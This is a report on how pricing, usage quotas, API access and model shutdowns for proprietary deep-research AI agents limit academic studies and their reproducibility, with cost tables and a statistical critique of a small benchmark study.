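# Cost and Access Barriers to Proprietary AI Research Agents and Their Effect on Academic Reproducibility

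## What research agents are, how they are sold and what reproducibility requires

A research agent is an AI system that plans, searches, reads and writes over many steps to answer a research question. The best known are "deep research" agents, which do this mainly on the web and return a report with citations. Google introduced the first product of that name in December 2024. OpenAI and Perplexity followed in February 2025 and Anthropic in April, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Research* (Xu and Peng, 2025), which examined more than 80 commercial and non-commercial systems. The survey distinguishes these systems from general chat assistants, which can answer a research question but do not organise and carry out the research by themselves. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) found that the term has no agreed definition and that its relation to similar terms, such as "deep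 search" and "AI scientist", is unclear.

The agents from these four companies are proprietary. The owner does not publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) or the agent's workings, and outsiders can use the agent only through the owner's website or its API, the interface through which a program sends requests and the company bills for them. Programmers were already publishing open-source agents, whose code is public, in early 2025. Some open-source agents call a proprietary model through an API, while others run on an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can download and run.

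### One request, step by step

OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for programmers, uses as its sample request a report on the economic impact of semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, on healthcare systems worldwide. A language model alone could answer only from its training. An agent combines a language model, called the backbone model, with a harness, which is code that gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure. The harness sends the request to the backbone model. If the model's output contains a tool call, such as a search for the price of semaglutide in Germany, the harness runs the search, adds the results to the existing text and calls the model again. Yu describes this cycle as thought, action, observation. It repeats until the harness meets a stopping condition and returns the answer.

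Commercial agents may run many such cycles at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how the company's own system worked with the Claude 4 models. A lead agent makes a plan, which for semaglutide might mean separate enquiries into prices, hospital admissions and insurers' spending. It saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. (A token is the unit of text in which companies bill API use, about three quarters of an English word.) The lead agent starts several subagents, which search in parallel and use what they read to revise their next queries. When they return their findings, the lead agent either sends out more subagents or writes the report. Finally, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents to decide where each citation belongs.

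Research agents use many tokens. Anthropic measured about 15 times as many as in an ordinary chat. Google estimates in *Gemini Deep Research agent* that a typical request uses about 80 searches, 250,000 input tokens and 60,000 output tokens. Pykälä and Kaski (2026) collected ten reports from the same agent for *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*. The median report was 5,292 words long, or roughly 7,000 tokens. If Google's estimate holds for their prompt, nearly nine tenths of the agent's output never reached the report.

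### Four parts that can change

Two runs of one request can differ because the backbone model, the harness, the search engine or the web has changed in between.

Owners usually announce a new backbone model, but changes to the harness are easier to miss. Anthropic, for instance, wrote into its agents' instructions that a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, while complex research needs more than ten subagents. Editing such a rule changes how much the agent reads. Anthropic also found that minor changes can cascade into large differences in behaviour. During an update, it runs the old and new versions side by side while it moves traffic between them, so two researchers who send the same prompt on the same afternoon may reach different harnesses without knowing it.

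Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, give some idea of how much a harness matters. They started with an open-source agent that sent one query, opened the top-ranked link and answered from that page. They rebuilt the harness to split the question into parts, search in rounds and give the answer in a fixed structure. On 60 test questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find but easy to check, the number of correct answers rose from zero to six.

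Search engines vary too. Every search in the benchmark from *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) goes through Tavily, a commercial search service that does not disclose its index, its ranking model or its rules on freshness. The same query can return different results on different days because people have edited or removed pages or because Tavily has changed its ranking. In a test in *DR Tulu* (2025), 100 queries sent to Google twice produced noticeably different results even when the two calls were nearly simultaneous, and the gap widened when the second call came a week later.

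Results would differ by chance even if all four parts stayed the same. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and in an agent an early difference grows because a different search term leads to different pages and then to different searches. Pykälä and Kaski sent Google's agent an identical prompt ten times and got reports that shared almost no citations. They could not tell how much of this came from the agent finding different pages and how much from the model summarising the same pages differently, which they attributed to the limits of the commercial API.

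An owner's secrecy can explain only some of this. A researcher with an open-source agent and a downloaded open-weight model can keep the backbone model and the harness fixed, but the search results will still change. Allabadi and colleagues had this problem with their own open-source agent, so they had it submit each query several times and keep the links that came up most often. To hold the search engine and the web constant as well, a study needs a frozen corpus, a stored set of documents that every agent searches in place of the live web. *When Search Agents Should Ask* recommends a cheaper substitute, which is to save and publish the raw search responses so that others can replay them.

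### Three routes of access

Most people use proprietary agents through a subscription website. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a subscriber can restrict the search to chosen sites, edit the proposed research plan and interrupt the work to redirect it. But the subscriber cannot fully control the prompt. OpenAI describes a process in which an intermediate model asks clarifying questions and then rewrites the request at greater length before the research model receives it. A paper that prints the question its authors typed may therefore omit the prompt the agent worked from.

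The website is also a poor place to keep records. The most important detail to record is the model version, but deep research in ChatGPT runs by default on the "latest" model, a label too vague to cite in a methods section. Users can choose an older model, but they do not always control which one runs. In April 2025, OpenAI began automatically switching paying users to a lighter model once they had used up their monthly allowance, according to The Decoder's *Deep research feature now available to free ChatGPT users*. OpenAI reported BrowseComp scores of 45.6% for the lighter model and 51.5% for the standard one, so a study that ran past its quota could have mixed two agents of different ability. The website also lacks a full trace, the record of an agent's searches, pages read and intermediate steps. ChatGPT now shows part of this record in an activity history beside the finished report.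 OpenAI (2025) described the process in ChatGPT as "abstracted away", in contrast to the API.

The API gives researchers more control over a run and a fuller record of it. OpenAI's API for deep research skipped the steps of clarifying and rewriting the prompt, so the model worked from exactly the text it received, and it let researchers cap the number of tool calls. It returned the search queries, the pages opened, any code the model ran and summaries of its reasoning. It also offered snapshots, which, according to OpenAI's *o3-deep-research* page, lock in one version of a model so that its behaviour stays consistent. Researchers can name the snapshot they used and call it again, but only until its shutdown date, when the provider starts refusing requests to it. Both of OpenAI's deep research snapshots were dated 26 June 2025, and their shutdown date was 23 July 2026, according to OpenAI's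 *Deprecations* page.

Google's API offers two dated preview versions of its agent. By default, the API omits the agent's intermediate reasoning, so a team that doesn't change this setting may end up with reports but no record of how the agent produced them. Even when researchers use a dated version from Google or OpenAI, the web that the agent searches can still change between runs.

Some agents are available only by invitation or application. In May 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it would gradually make Co-Scientist, which proposes and ranks scientific hypotheses, available to individual researchers through its Gemini for Science programme. The Google executives Kohli and Matias wrote in *Gemini for Science* that people could register their interest, that organisations such as Bayer Crop Science and the US National Labs already had the tool in a private preview, and that a group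 of "trusted testers" was trying out Google's systems. The owner of such an agent decides who can run the experiment, and a team that wants to check a published result may be unable to get access.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Researchers use "reproducible" to mean several different things. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society that awards badges to papers whose materials or results have passed a review, distinguishes three meanings. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines each by who obtains the result and whose artifacts they use. An artifact is a digital object that the authors made for the study or that the experiment generated, such as software, scripts or raw data. Until May 2020, ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round, so older papers may use the terms in their earlier senses. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology*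 (2020) swapped them to match the usage of other sciences.

| Aim | Who obtains the result, and with what | What this needs from the agent's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same researchers, with their own set-up | A version that stays fixed throughout the study, and a quota that allows repeat runs |
| Reproducibility | An independent team, with the first team's artifacts | The same version still in service when the second team starts, and admission for that team |
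| Replicability | An independent team, with artifacts it has developed itself | Access to the agent, if the claim is about that agent; if the claim is about a method, enough disclosure to build it again |

None of the three requires the same report word for word. ACM's full definitions require the second team to obtain the measurement "with stated precision" and "on multiple trials". For a research agent, the measurement would usually be an average, such as the share of questions it answers correctly, with a margin that reflects how much the runs vary. A single run per question gives no such margin, so repeat runs are part of the basic cost of a study.

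A proprietary agent causes the most trouble in the middle row, because the authors do not own the main artifact. They can share their prompts, scoring code, collected reports and any traces the API returned, which lets a second team check the grading. That team cannot run the agent again unless the owner still offers the same version and lets the team use it.

### Money and access

The obstacles fall into two groups, depending on whether paying would remove them. The financial barrier is the price of a run multiplied by the number of questions, agents and repeats. At Google's estimate of $1 to $3 for a typical task, one pass through BrowseComp's 1,266 questions would cost about $1,300 to $3,800. Allabadi and colleagues described the cost of running the full benchmark as large, "especially for academic labs", and drew a subset of 120 questions from it.

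Access barriers affect even researchers who can afford an agent. They include quotas, the lack of an API, eligibility limited by country or invitation, hidden workings, and withdrawal of the version under study. Cost and access barriers overlap somewhat. A more expensive subscription often buys a larger quota, and OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model's shutdown date. But the two kinds of barrier call for different remedies, since free credits would help a laboratory that cannot afford ten runs but not one that needs a model version that no longer exists.

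Academics themselves have complained about barriers to studying research agents. BrowseComp tested only closed systems from OpenAI, which Allabadi and colleagues called "a significant barrier for researchers seeking to understand, evaluate, and advance DRAs" (deep research agents). They were still able to test two proprietary agents, one from Anthropic and one from Google, on their 60 test questions, though cost limited the size of the study. The general claim is that barriers of money and access reduce what academics can study about research agents and what they can check of each other's results. Testing this claim takes several kinds of evidence, because price lists don't show which studies researchers gave up, and a rerun can fail because of the agent's owner, the search engine, the web or chance.

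## Evidence from price lists and usage limits

Companies charge for research agents in two main ways. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for a limited amount of use over a given period. API users pay for each token, so larger experiments cost more. A subscription does not cover API use, so a university that already buys subscriptions for its staff needs a second budget for API experiments. OpenAI, for example, charges $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus and bills API use separately.

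### What a subscription allows

When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, only subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan could use it. They got 100 queries a month, according to BGR's *Here's How Often You Can Use Deep Research With ChatGPT Plus*. Within weeks OpenAI opened the agent to its cheaper plans, including Edu, its plan for universities. eWeek's *OpenAI Expands Deep Research to All Paying ChatGPT Users* reports that these plans got 10 queries a month, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Deep Research Available for All Paid Users* reports that the Pro quota rose to 120. In April OpenAI added a lighter model with its own quota, and The Decoder listed the new limits.

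The last column gives the number of months one account would need to run the agent once on each of the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts.

| Date | Plan | Reports a month | Months for 1,266 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February 2025 | Pro | 100 | 13 |
| Late February 2025 | Pro | 120 | 11 |
| Late February 2025 | Plus | 10 | 127 |
| April 2025 | Pro | 125 standard, 125 light | 11 on the standard model, 6 on both |
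| April 2025 | Plus | 10 standard, 15 light | 127 on the standard model, 51 on both |
| April 2025 | Free | 5 light | 254 |

Under the April rules, a Pro subscriber using only the standard model would have needed 11 months and $2,200 for a single pass. A Plus subscriber, at $20 a month, would have needed more than ten years and paid $2,540 in total. On both plans, the wait is a bigger obstacle than the fee. Five passes on a Pro account would take over four years, and few agents stay unchanged for anywhere near that long.

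Ten colleagues with Pro accounts could share the questions and finish in just over a month. But their accounts might not behave the same way, because ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations. Yang, Tao and Huang (2026), in *Idea2Prior*, list this as a limitation of their test of ChatGPT's deep research. They started a new conversation for each question, but the person running the test had left the memory feature on during earlier testing.

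OpenAI's automatic switch to the lighter model created a different risk, that a team would mix reports from two models without knowing it. A Plus subscriber who used the whole allowance would have got 15 of every 25 reports from the lighter model. Based on OpenAI's own BrowseComp scores for the two models, that mixture would score about 48%, against 51.5% for the standard model alone. In a sample of 120 questions, the size that Allabadi and colleagues drew, chance alone typically shifts a score by four or five percentage points, so the team could not have detected the switch from its results.

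OpenAI's current pages do not describe an automatic switch to a weaker agent. Subscribers who reach their limit can wait for it to reset, upgrade or buy credits, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. If that is the whole policy, a study that runs out of quota now stops. This is better for research than continuing with a weaker agent, because the researchers can see the gap in their data. They still have to record which model version and subscription plan they used. Yang and colleagues tested the deep research websites of ChatGPT and Gemini in October 2026 but did not record the model versions or subscription plans, so readers cannot tell which quotas applied or which models produced the scores.

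OpenAI's public pages give no figures for usage limits, so nobody can use them to update the table to late 2026. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed "limited" deep research on the free plan and an "expanded" version on Plus. The deep research help page says usage "varies by plan" and refers subscribers to a counter inside the product, which resets every 30 days on plans with a fixed monthly allowance. A researcher therefore has to subscribe before finding out how many runs the subscription buys. At universities with an Edu workspace, administrators also control access to deep research, according to OpenAI.

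Allowances can also change during a study. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI stopped selling new $200 Pro subscriptions because of demand for its GPT-6 Astra model. The plan returned on 30 September at the same price with about half the earlier allowance (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). OpenAI argued that cheaper models and the removal of a five-hour cap would make up for the cut. Existing subscribers could keep their old allowance until 29 October (OpenAI, *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*). After complaints, OpenAI doubled the limits on all its Pro plans, which by then cost $100, $200 and $500 a month. The change took effect immediately (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*).

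In December OpenAI merged the allowances for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, into a single allowance measured in tokens. According to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, subscribers could then reach their limit up to 40% faster and had no clear way to see how much work a token would cover.

The September and October changes mainly affected Codex and Work, another agent in ChatGPT, and may not have changed the deep research quota. The effect of the December change is less clear. OpenAI exempts only its "Instant" chat from the shared allowance, which suggests that deep research uses it, but the deep research page still shows how many tasks remain. If deep research shares the allowance, a researcher who also writes code with Codex will have fewer runs left for an experiment.

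### What one task costs through an API

API prices are easier to turn into a budget. With prices in dollars per million tokens, the cost of a task is:

Cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

Yang and colleagues measured the workload of their own system, Idea2Prior, which takes a rough research idea and ranks up to five papers that match it. Over 30 queries, it averaged 298,594 input tokens and 89,490 output tokens per query. This workload seems realistic enough to use in the formula, since it is close to Google's estimate of 250,000 input tokens and 60,000 output tokens for a typical task on its deep research agent.

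*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) gives the two companies' list prices from June to October 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June at $5 for input and $30 for output. At those rates, the input costs $1.49 and the output $2.68, for a total of $4.18 when added before rounding. The table repeats the calculation for other models. Its first row uses the published rates of OpenAI's deep research model, which the company shut down in July.

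| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | One task | 1,266 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research (shut down) | $10 / $40 | $6.57 | $8,312 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $7.46 | $9,445 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, at launch | $5 / $30 | $4.18 | $5,289 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $2.98 | $3,778 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | $1.49 | $1,889 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after its price cut | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.17 | $212 |
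| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.07 | $94 |

The most expensive models cost a hundred times as much as the cheapest. Five passes through the benchmark would cost about $47,000 on Astra and under $500 on GPT-6 Luna. A team can still use a cheap model to test whether a new way of splitting up questions helps an agent, but measuring how well the best available agents perform requires paying for the best models.

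These figures are rough, and the token counts behind them are probably too low. Idea2Prior's logs had no usage record for 1,491 requests, and Yang and colleagues' totals leave out charges for tools. Idea2Prior also returns a short ranked list, and an agent that writes a long report or searches for an obscure fact may use a different number of tokens. But Yang and colleagues' own bill averaged only about 9 cents a task in a separate sample of nine queries.

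Search fees are charged on top of the token bill. If a search costs one cent, the 80 searches in Google's typical task would add $0.80, which is about a tenth of the token bill on Astra but more than ten times the bill on GPT-6 Luna. Searching would cost about $1,000 for the whole benchmark, whichever model the team chose. Switching to a cheaper model therefore saves little once search fees make up most of the budget.

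The formula also leaves out caching. At each step, an agent resends the earlier text along with anything new, and providers charge less for input they have stored from an earlier step. Input to GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million tokens, or $0.10 if it is stored. If all of Idea2Prior's input had come from storage, a task on that model would have cost $0.92 rather than $1.49. The saving can disappear if the provider also charges for storing the text. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, these charges made up 74% of the estimated cost of running Claude Fable 5.1.

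OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra and multiplies the output price by 1.5 when a single request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, according to *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026). Idea2Prior spreads its reading over many requests, so it can avoid the surcharge. Putting the whole workload into one request would raise the cost from $7.46 to $12.68. Two teams could therefore pay quite different amounts to run the same model on the same questions, depending on how their code divides the text among requests.

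Google publishes estimated prices for its own agent of $1 to $3 per task for the standard version and $3 to $7 for Max, a more thorough version. Yang and colleagues checked these prices in October 2026. One pass through BrowseComp with Max would cost about $3,800 to $8,900, roughly the range from Opus 5.5 to Astra in the table. Google does not guarantee its per-task estimates, because the charge depends on how much the agent reads and searches.

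### Falling prices

The main objection to treating cost as a barrier is that prices are falling very quickly. The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

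The same trend may not hold for research agents, because the five benchmarks do not include web research, where searches and reading long pages add to the cost. If it did hold, the $8,312 benchmark run on o3-deep-research would cost about $640 a year later, and most academic groups could stop worrying about the expense. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, also find that the decline slows over time, from 66% a quarter when models first reach a level of performance to 32% a quarter two years later. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

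Price lists from 2026 also show large cuts. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July, about a month after announcing it. In September it released GPT-6 Sol at half the already discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same day, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at 20% less than Opus 5 for both input and output. Woolf found no sign that the companies had lowered quality to make these cuts.

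Reproducing an earlier study requires the original model, so falling prices help only if that model itself gets cheaper. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices to separate price cuts on existing models from savings offered by new ones. Tracked from month to month, the price of an existing model fell on average by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. After adjusting for capability, prices fell by about 40% a year, with a wide margin of error, but all of that decline came from new and better models entering the market. It therefore benefits teams that can switch to the newest model. GPT-5.6 Luna was an exception, since OpenAI cut its price when it was already on sale.

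Zhu's rate is also far lower than Epoch AI's, but Epoch AI follows the cheapest model at each level of performance, while Zhu averages across the market. Zhu's adjusted index did not fall between January and July 2026, although most of the cuts that Woolf lists came after that. Zhu also could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, which is closer to what a research agent's user pays. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's finding because Zhu applied token counts from a single mid-2026 measurement to all earlier months. Zhu says the data cannot test Epoch AI's result.

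### Low prices and high bills

Another objection is that newer agents use more tokens, which could offset the fall in prices. Woolf reproduces figures from Vercel, whose service routes requests to many providers' models. The average cost per token there had fallen to 43% of its April 2026 level by October, yet total spending had risen. Spending may have risen because each task now takes more tokens, or because customers ran more tasks.

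In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with lower list prices cost less to run. They ran eight models on 12 kinds of task and compared every pair of models on every task, for a total of 336 comparisons. In 32% of them, the model with the lower list price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a list price 80% below that of GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more over all the tasks. An earlier version of the paper, with nine tasks and fewer tests of agents, put the share at 21.8%.

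Most of the difference came from thinking tokens, the text that a model generates while working towards an answer. Users usually don't see this text, but they pay for it as output. In one example from the earlier version, GPT-5.2 solved a problem about lottery odds with 1,023 output tokens, while Gemini 3 Flash used 12,335, almost all of them thinking. Gemini 3 Flash therefore cost about two and a half times as much, despite its lower listed price. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without thinking tokens, the number of reversals fell by 70%. In the later version, which includes agents, a second cause was that some models took up to ten times as many steps as others on the same task.

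The study compares models that were on sale at the same time, so it does not show that newer agents use more tokens than older ones. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out two other limits. Chen and colleagues ran each model at only one reasoning setting, although users can often set a model to think less. They also analysed cost separately from quality, so some of the models that cost more than expected may have given better answers. Their most extreme case, a 28-fold reversal, compared Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, but an example in which both models used extended thinking showed a reversal of about sixfold.

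*Science Prediction Universe* found that list prices were a much better guide to cost. Input tokens per run varied only sevenfold across the agents it tested, and differences in price explained most of the range in cost. The cheapest agent used 2.6 times as many input tokens as one running on GPT-6 Astra at a medium setting but cost about 2% as much.

The two results are compatible. When one model's price is a hundred times another's, as with Astra and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper model still costs only a tenth as much to run if it uses ten times as many tokens. When the prices are within a factor of two or three, a difference in token use can easily make the model with the lower list price cost more to run. A team choosing between GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 therefore learns little about its bill from the price list and would do better to run a small pilot.

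The pilot needs a fair number of questions. Chen and colleagues sent the same query to the same model repeatedly and found that the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. This variation largely averages out over a benchmark with hundreds of questions, but an estimate from a handful of trial runs could be badly wrong. Academics therefore find it hard to state a study's cost in a grant application before paying for part of the study.

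Price lists cannot show whether cost stopped anyone. A pass through BrowseComp on GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $1,900 at list price, which may be a minor expense for a large laboratory but out of reach for a doctoral student without a grant. Some customers also pay less. Zhu notes that providers give discounts for large commitments and negotiate private agreements that leave no public record, and some academics get free access. Finding out whether researchers dropped questions, repeat runs or whole agents because of the price requires looking at what they spent on their studies and what they left out.

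## Evidence from what published studies spent and left out

Some papers on research agents report their costs, and a few also report what they left out to stay within a budget. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 144 research requests, scored each report on how much of its topic it covered, and listed the cost of each stage. *ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested five agents on 200 questions based on academic papers and recorded the cost of three of the agents.

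### What one task cost

| Study | Agent | Cost per task | Tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | o3 Deep Research (OpenAI) | $2.13 | 144 | $307 |
| | Claude Opus 5 with web search | $1.81 | 144 | $261 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | $1.30 | 144 | $187 |
| | Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | $0.56 | 144 | $80 |
| | Qwen Deep Research | $0.21 | 144 | $30 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash in a local harness | $0.0125 | 144 | $1.79 |
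| Guo and colleagues | o3 Deep Research (OpenAI) | $1.76 | 200 | $351 |
| | Perplexity | $0.68 | 200 | $135 |
| | Grok | $0.36 | 200 | $72 |

OpenAI's agent cost a similar amount in both studies, although they were about a year apart and used different questions. In each, the cost was a third or less of the $6.57 per task estimated above from OpenAI's list prices. Discounts for stored input may explain part of the gap, and the agent may also have read less than the estimate assumed. At $2.13 a question, running BrowseComp once would have cost about $2,700 instead of $8,312, provided its questions needed no more searching than these requests did.

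OpenAI's agent cost 170 times as much per report as DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the two did different amounts of work. The local harness searched a stored copy of Wikipedia, which has no search fees, and capped the number of searches and pages. DeepSeek's reports averaged about 1,500 words, compared with 5,300 for OpenAI's. A team's own harness isn't always cheaper. Qwen3.8 Max cost 44 cents a report in the local harness and 9 cents with its maker's built-in web search.

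Three of the 16 agents (o3 Deep Research, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) accounted for 71% of what Huang and colleagues spent on reports. Dropping them would have saved $754 but removed the study's highest-scoring agent, Claude Opus 5. A small team therefore has the strongest financial reason to leave out the agents readers most want to know about.

Guo and colleagues have no cost figure for Google's agent because it had no public API and they ran it by hand on its website. This access barrier did not keep the agent out of the study, but it replaced API fees with unpaid labour that the cost table does not count.

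### From one report to a whole study

A few dollars per report is affordable for almost any laboratory. The cost of a study grows because several quantities multiply:

Cost = building the test + tasks × agents × runs per task × (cost of a report + cost of grading it)

Huang and colleagues spent $3,309: $1,611 on building the test, $1,069 on reports and $629 on grading. They collected only one report per agent for each request. Writing and grading the reports for five runs would have cost about $1,730 for OpenAI's agent alone, and about $6,900 for four agents at that price.

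Grading takes up the largest share of the budget when the agent is cheap. A language model checked each report against roughly 300 criteria, at an average cost of 27 cents per report. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a report for just over a penny, so grading it cost about 22 times as much as producing it. Running all 144 requests five times with DeepSeek would cost about $206, including grading. Only $9 of that would go to the agent, so a cheaper agent would hardly reduce the total.

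The published total also leaves out work on discarded topics. Huang and colleagues mapped 240 topics from Wikipedia and drew three requests from each, then kept 48 topics (144 requests). The reported construction cost covers only the topics they kept. They also had the OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen agents write reports on all 720 candidate requests, but scaled the reported costs down to 144 requests. At the average prices they give, running those three agents cost about $2,084, not the $417 in the published total. If each discarded topic cost as much to map as each one they kept, the whole project cost roughly $10,000, about three times the published total.

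A second team would not have to pay for most of this, since it could reuse the finished test. Rerunning and regrading all 16 agents once would cost about $1,700 at the original prices. A team that already had the reports could check the grading for $629. But a full rerun is no longer possible, because OpenAI shut down o3 Deep Research just after its reports were produced on 21 and 22 July 2026.

Development took up an even larger share of the budget for *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks agents to forecast, for example, which of four scientific papers will be cited most. The agents worked offline on stored data, so the benchmark's costs are only a rough guide to the cost of studying web research. Developing the benchmark cost $11,364, but the bills listed for the 11 models add up to about $4,815. The other $6,550 presumably went on construction, trial runs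 and discarded runs. A grant application that budgeted only for the final experiments would have covered less than half of the total.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) kept its costs down by capping spending on model calls in advance. Its agents tried to improve on the methods in five published machine-learning papers by writing code and running experiments. Each run could spend up to $10 on model calls and last up to 12 hours. The main experiment had three runs per paper, and the team later gave the best run on each paper another $10 and 12 hours. Model calls for this part of the study could therefore cost no more than $200, but the cap did not cover the powerful graphics processor the team also needed.

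| Study | Scale | Spending on models | Costs missing from that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 16 agents, 144 requests, one run each | $3,309 | Discarded topics and reports, human annotators |
| Guo and colleagues | Three agents with recorded costs, 200 questions | $559 | Grading, manual runs of Google's agent, human annotators |
| Ye and colleagues | 11 models, several budgets per model | $11,364 | Staff time |
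| Garikaparthi and colleagues | One agent, five papers, three runs each, five extensions | At most $200 | Graphics processor, tests of other agents |

Budget caps this low are feasible for only some kinds of research task. Garikaparthi and colleagues compare their $10 to $20 per run with about $123 for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, and about $466 for PaperBench, in which agents reproduce published papers. At $466 a run, the 15 runs in their main experiment would have cost about $7,000.

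Hardware limits also affected which papers the benchmark includes. The selection started from 1,387 candidates and excluded, among others, any whose experiments needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. This makes the benchmark easier for other laboratories to rerun, which was one of its aims, but it also restricts the results to research that is cheap to carry out.

### A university study that cut its costs

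None of these bills shows what a team gave up for lack of money. Allabadi and colleagues, at the University of Missouri and Duke University, are more explicit about this in the study described earlier, in which a rebuilt open-source agent went from zero to six correct answers on 60 BrowseComp questions.

They scaled back the study at almost every stage. They reduced BrowseComp to 120 questions with a similar mix of topics, using half to develop the agent and half to test it. They noted that two other recent benchmarks were of similar size, with 89 and 130 tasks, and that the creators of those benchmarks had also mentioned the cost of running searches. They chose GPT-4o-mini, a small proprietary model accessed through OpenAI's API, as the backbone model partly because it was cheap. They left out two newer open-source agents, DeepResearcher and WebThinker, because their computing budget was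 limited and both agents had appeared so recently.

The agent was also limited to six rounds of searches and 210 seconds per question. It ran out of time on 15 of the 60 test questions and took an average of 198 seconds on the other 45. Allabadi and colleagues thought looser limits would probably have raised its score but did not have the resources to test this. The 10% success rate therefore reflects the agent's performance under tight limits, and its best possible score could be much higher.

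Allabadi and colleagues did not test ChatGPT's deep research, the most important agent for their comparison, because it had no public API. They quoted OpenAI's own results on the full benchmark, which ranged from about 10% to 51.5% depending on how much computing the agent used. OpenAI did not disclose those amounts, so its scores cannot be fairly compared with the 10% from the study's own tests.

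The team could probably have overcome this barrier. Under the April 2025 quotas, someone with a Pro subscription could have entered all 60 test questions by hand within a month, as Guo and colleagues did for Google's agent. On the Plus plan, the same questions would have taken six months with the standard model. The paper cites other work from June 2025, the month of OpenAI's deep research snapshots, so the API may have become available while the team was finishing the study.

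The agents from Anthropic and Google both scored 0%. Allabadi and colleagues noticed that these agents often wrote long reports, while the test requires a short answer in a fixed format, which the team had designed its own agent to produce. The two products did badly on this test as the team ran it, but their scores don't measure how often they found the right fact.

### How much 60 questions can settle

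The open-source agent answered 6 of 60 questions correctly, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 5% to 20%. For an agent with no correct answers, the interval is 0% to about 6%. Because the two intervals overlap slightly, a direct test is more informative. If the two agents were equally good, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.03 by Fisher's exact test. A test that accounts for the agents answering the same questions gives almost the same result.

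The improvement over the original agent is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even in a study this small, but its size is very uncertain. The new agent's true success rate could be 5%, which would make it a minor advance, or 20%, which is twice the reported score.

The evidence about why the new agent did better is much weaker. To save money, Allabadi and colleagues ran their ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, on only 20 of the test questions. The complete agent answered five correctly. It answered one correctly without the component that splits up questions, one without the component that revises the search plan, and none without the fixed answer format.

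Allabadi and colleagues concluded that each component played a critical role. In the first two comparisons, five correct answers against one gives a p-value of about 0.18 on Fisher's test, so chance could easily explain the difference. In the third, five against none gives about 0.05, or about 0.06 with a paired test. This is suggestive, but one such result among three comparisons is not very surprising.

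The ablation subset also looks unusual. The complete agent answered five of these 20 questions but only six of all 60. If both figures come from the same run, a random draw of 20 questions would include at least five of the six successes only about 1% of the time. The subset may have included that many by chance, or the team may have run the agent again for the ablations and got different answers. Repeat runs would have distinguished the two, but the paper reports a single score for each version of the agent.

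The cause of the drop from 20% on the development questions to 10% on the test questions is similarly uncertain. Allabadi and colleagues suggest that they may have tuned the agent too closely to the development questions, but they do not reach a conclusion. The difference between 12 and 6 correct answers out of 60 has a p-value of about 0.20, so chance could also explain it.

Asking more questions would reduce the margin of error, but the cost rises quickly because halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The table shows approximate margins for an agent that answers about half the questions correctly. The last column uses the $2.13 per report that Huang and colleagues paid for OpenAI's agent and excludes the cost of grading.

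| Questions | 95% margin of error | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 percentage points | $43 |
| 60 | ±13 points | $128 |
| 120 | ±9 points | $256 |
| 1,266 | ±3 points | $2,697 |

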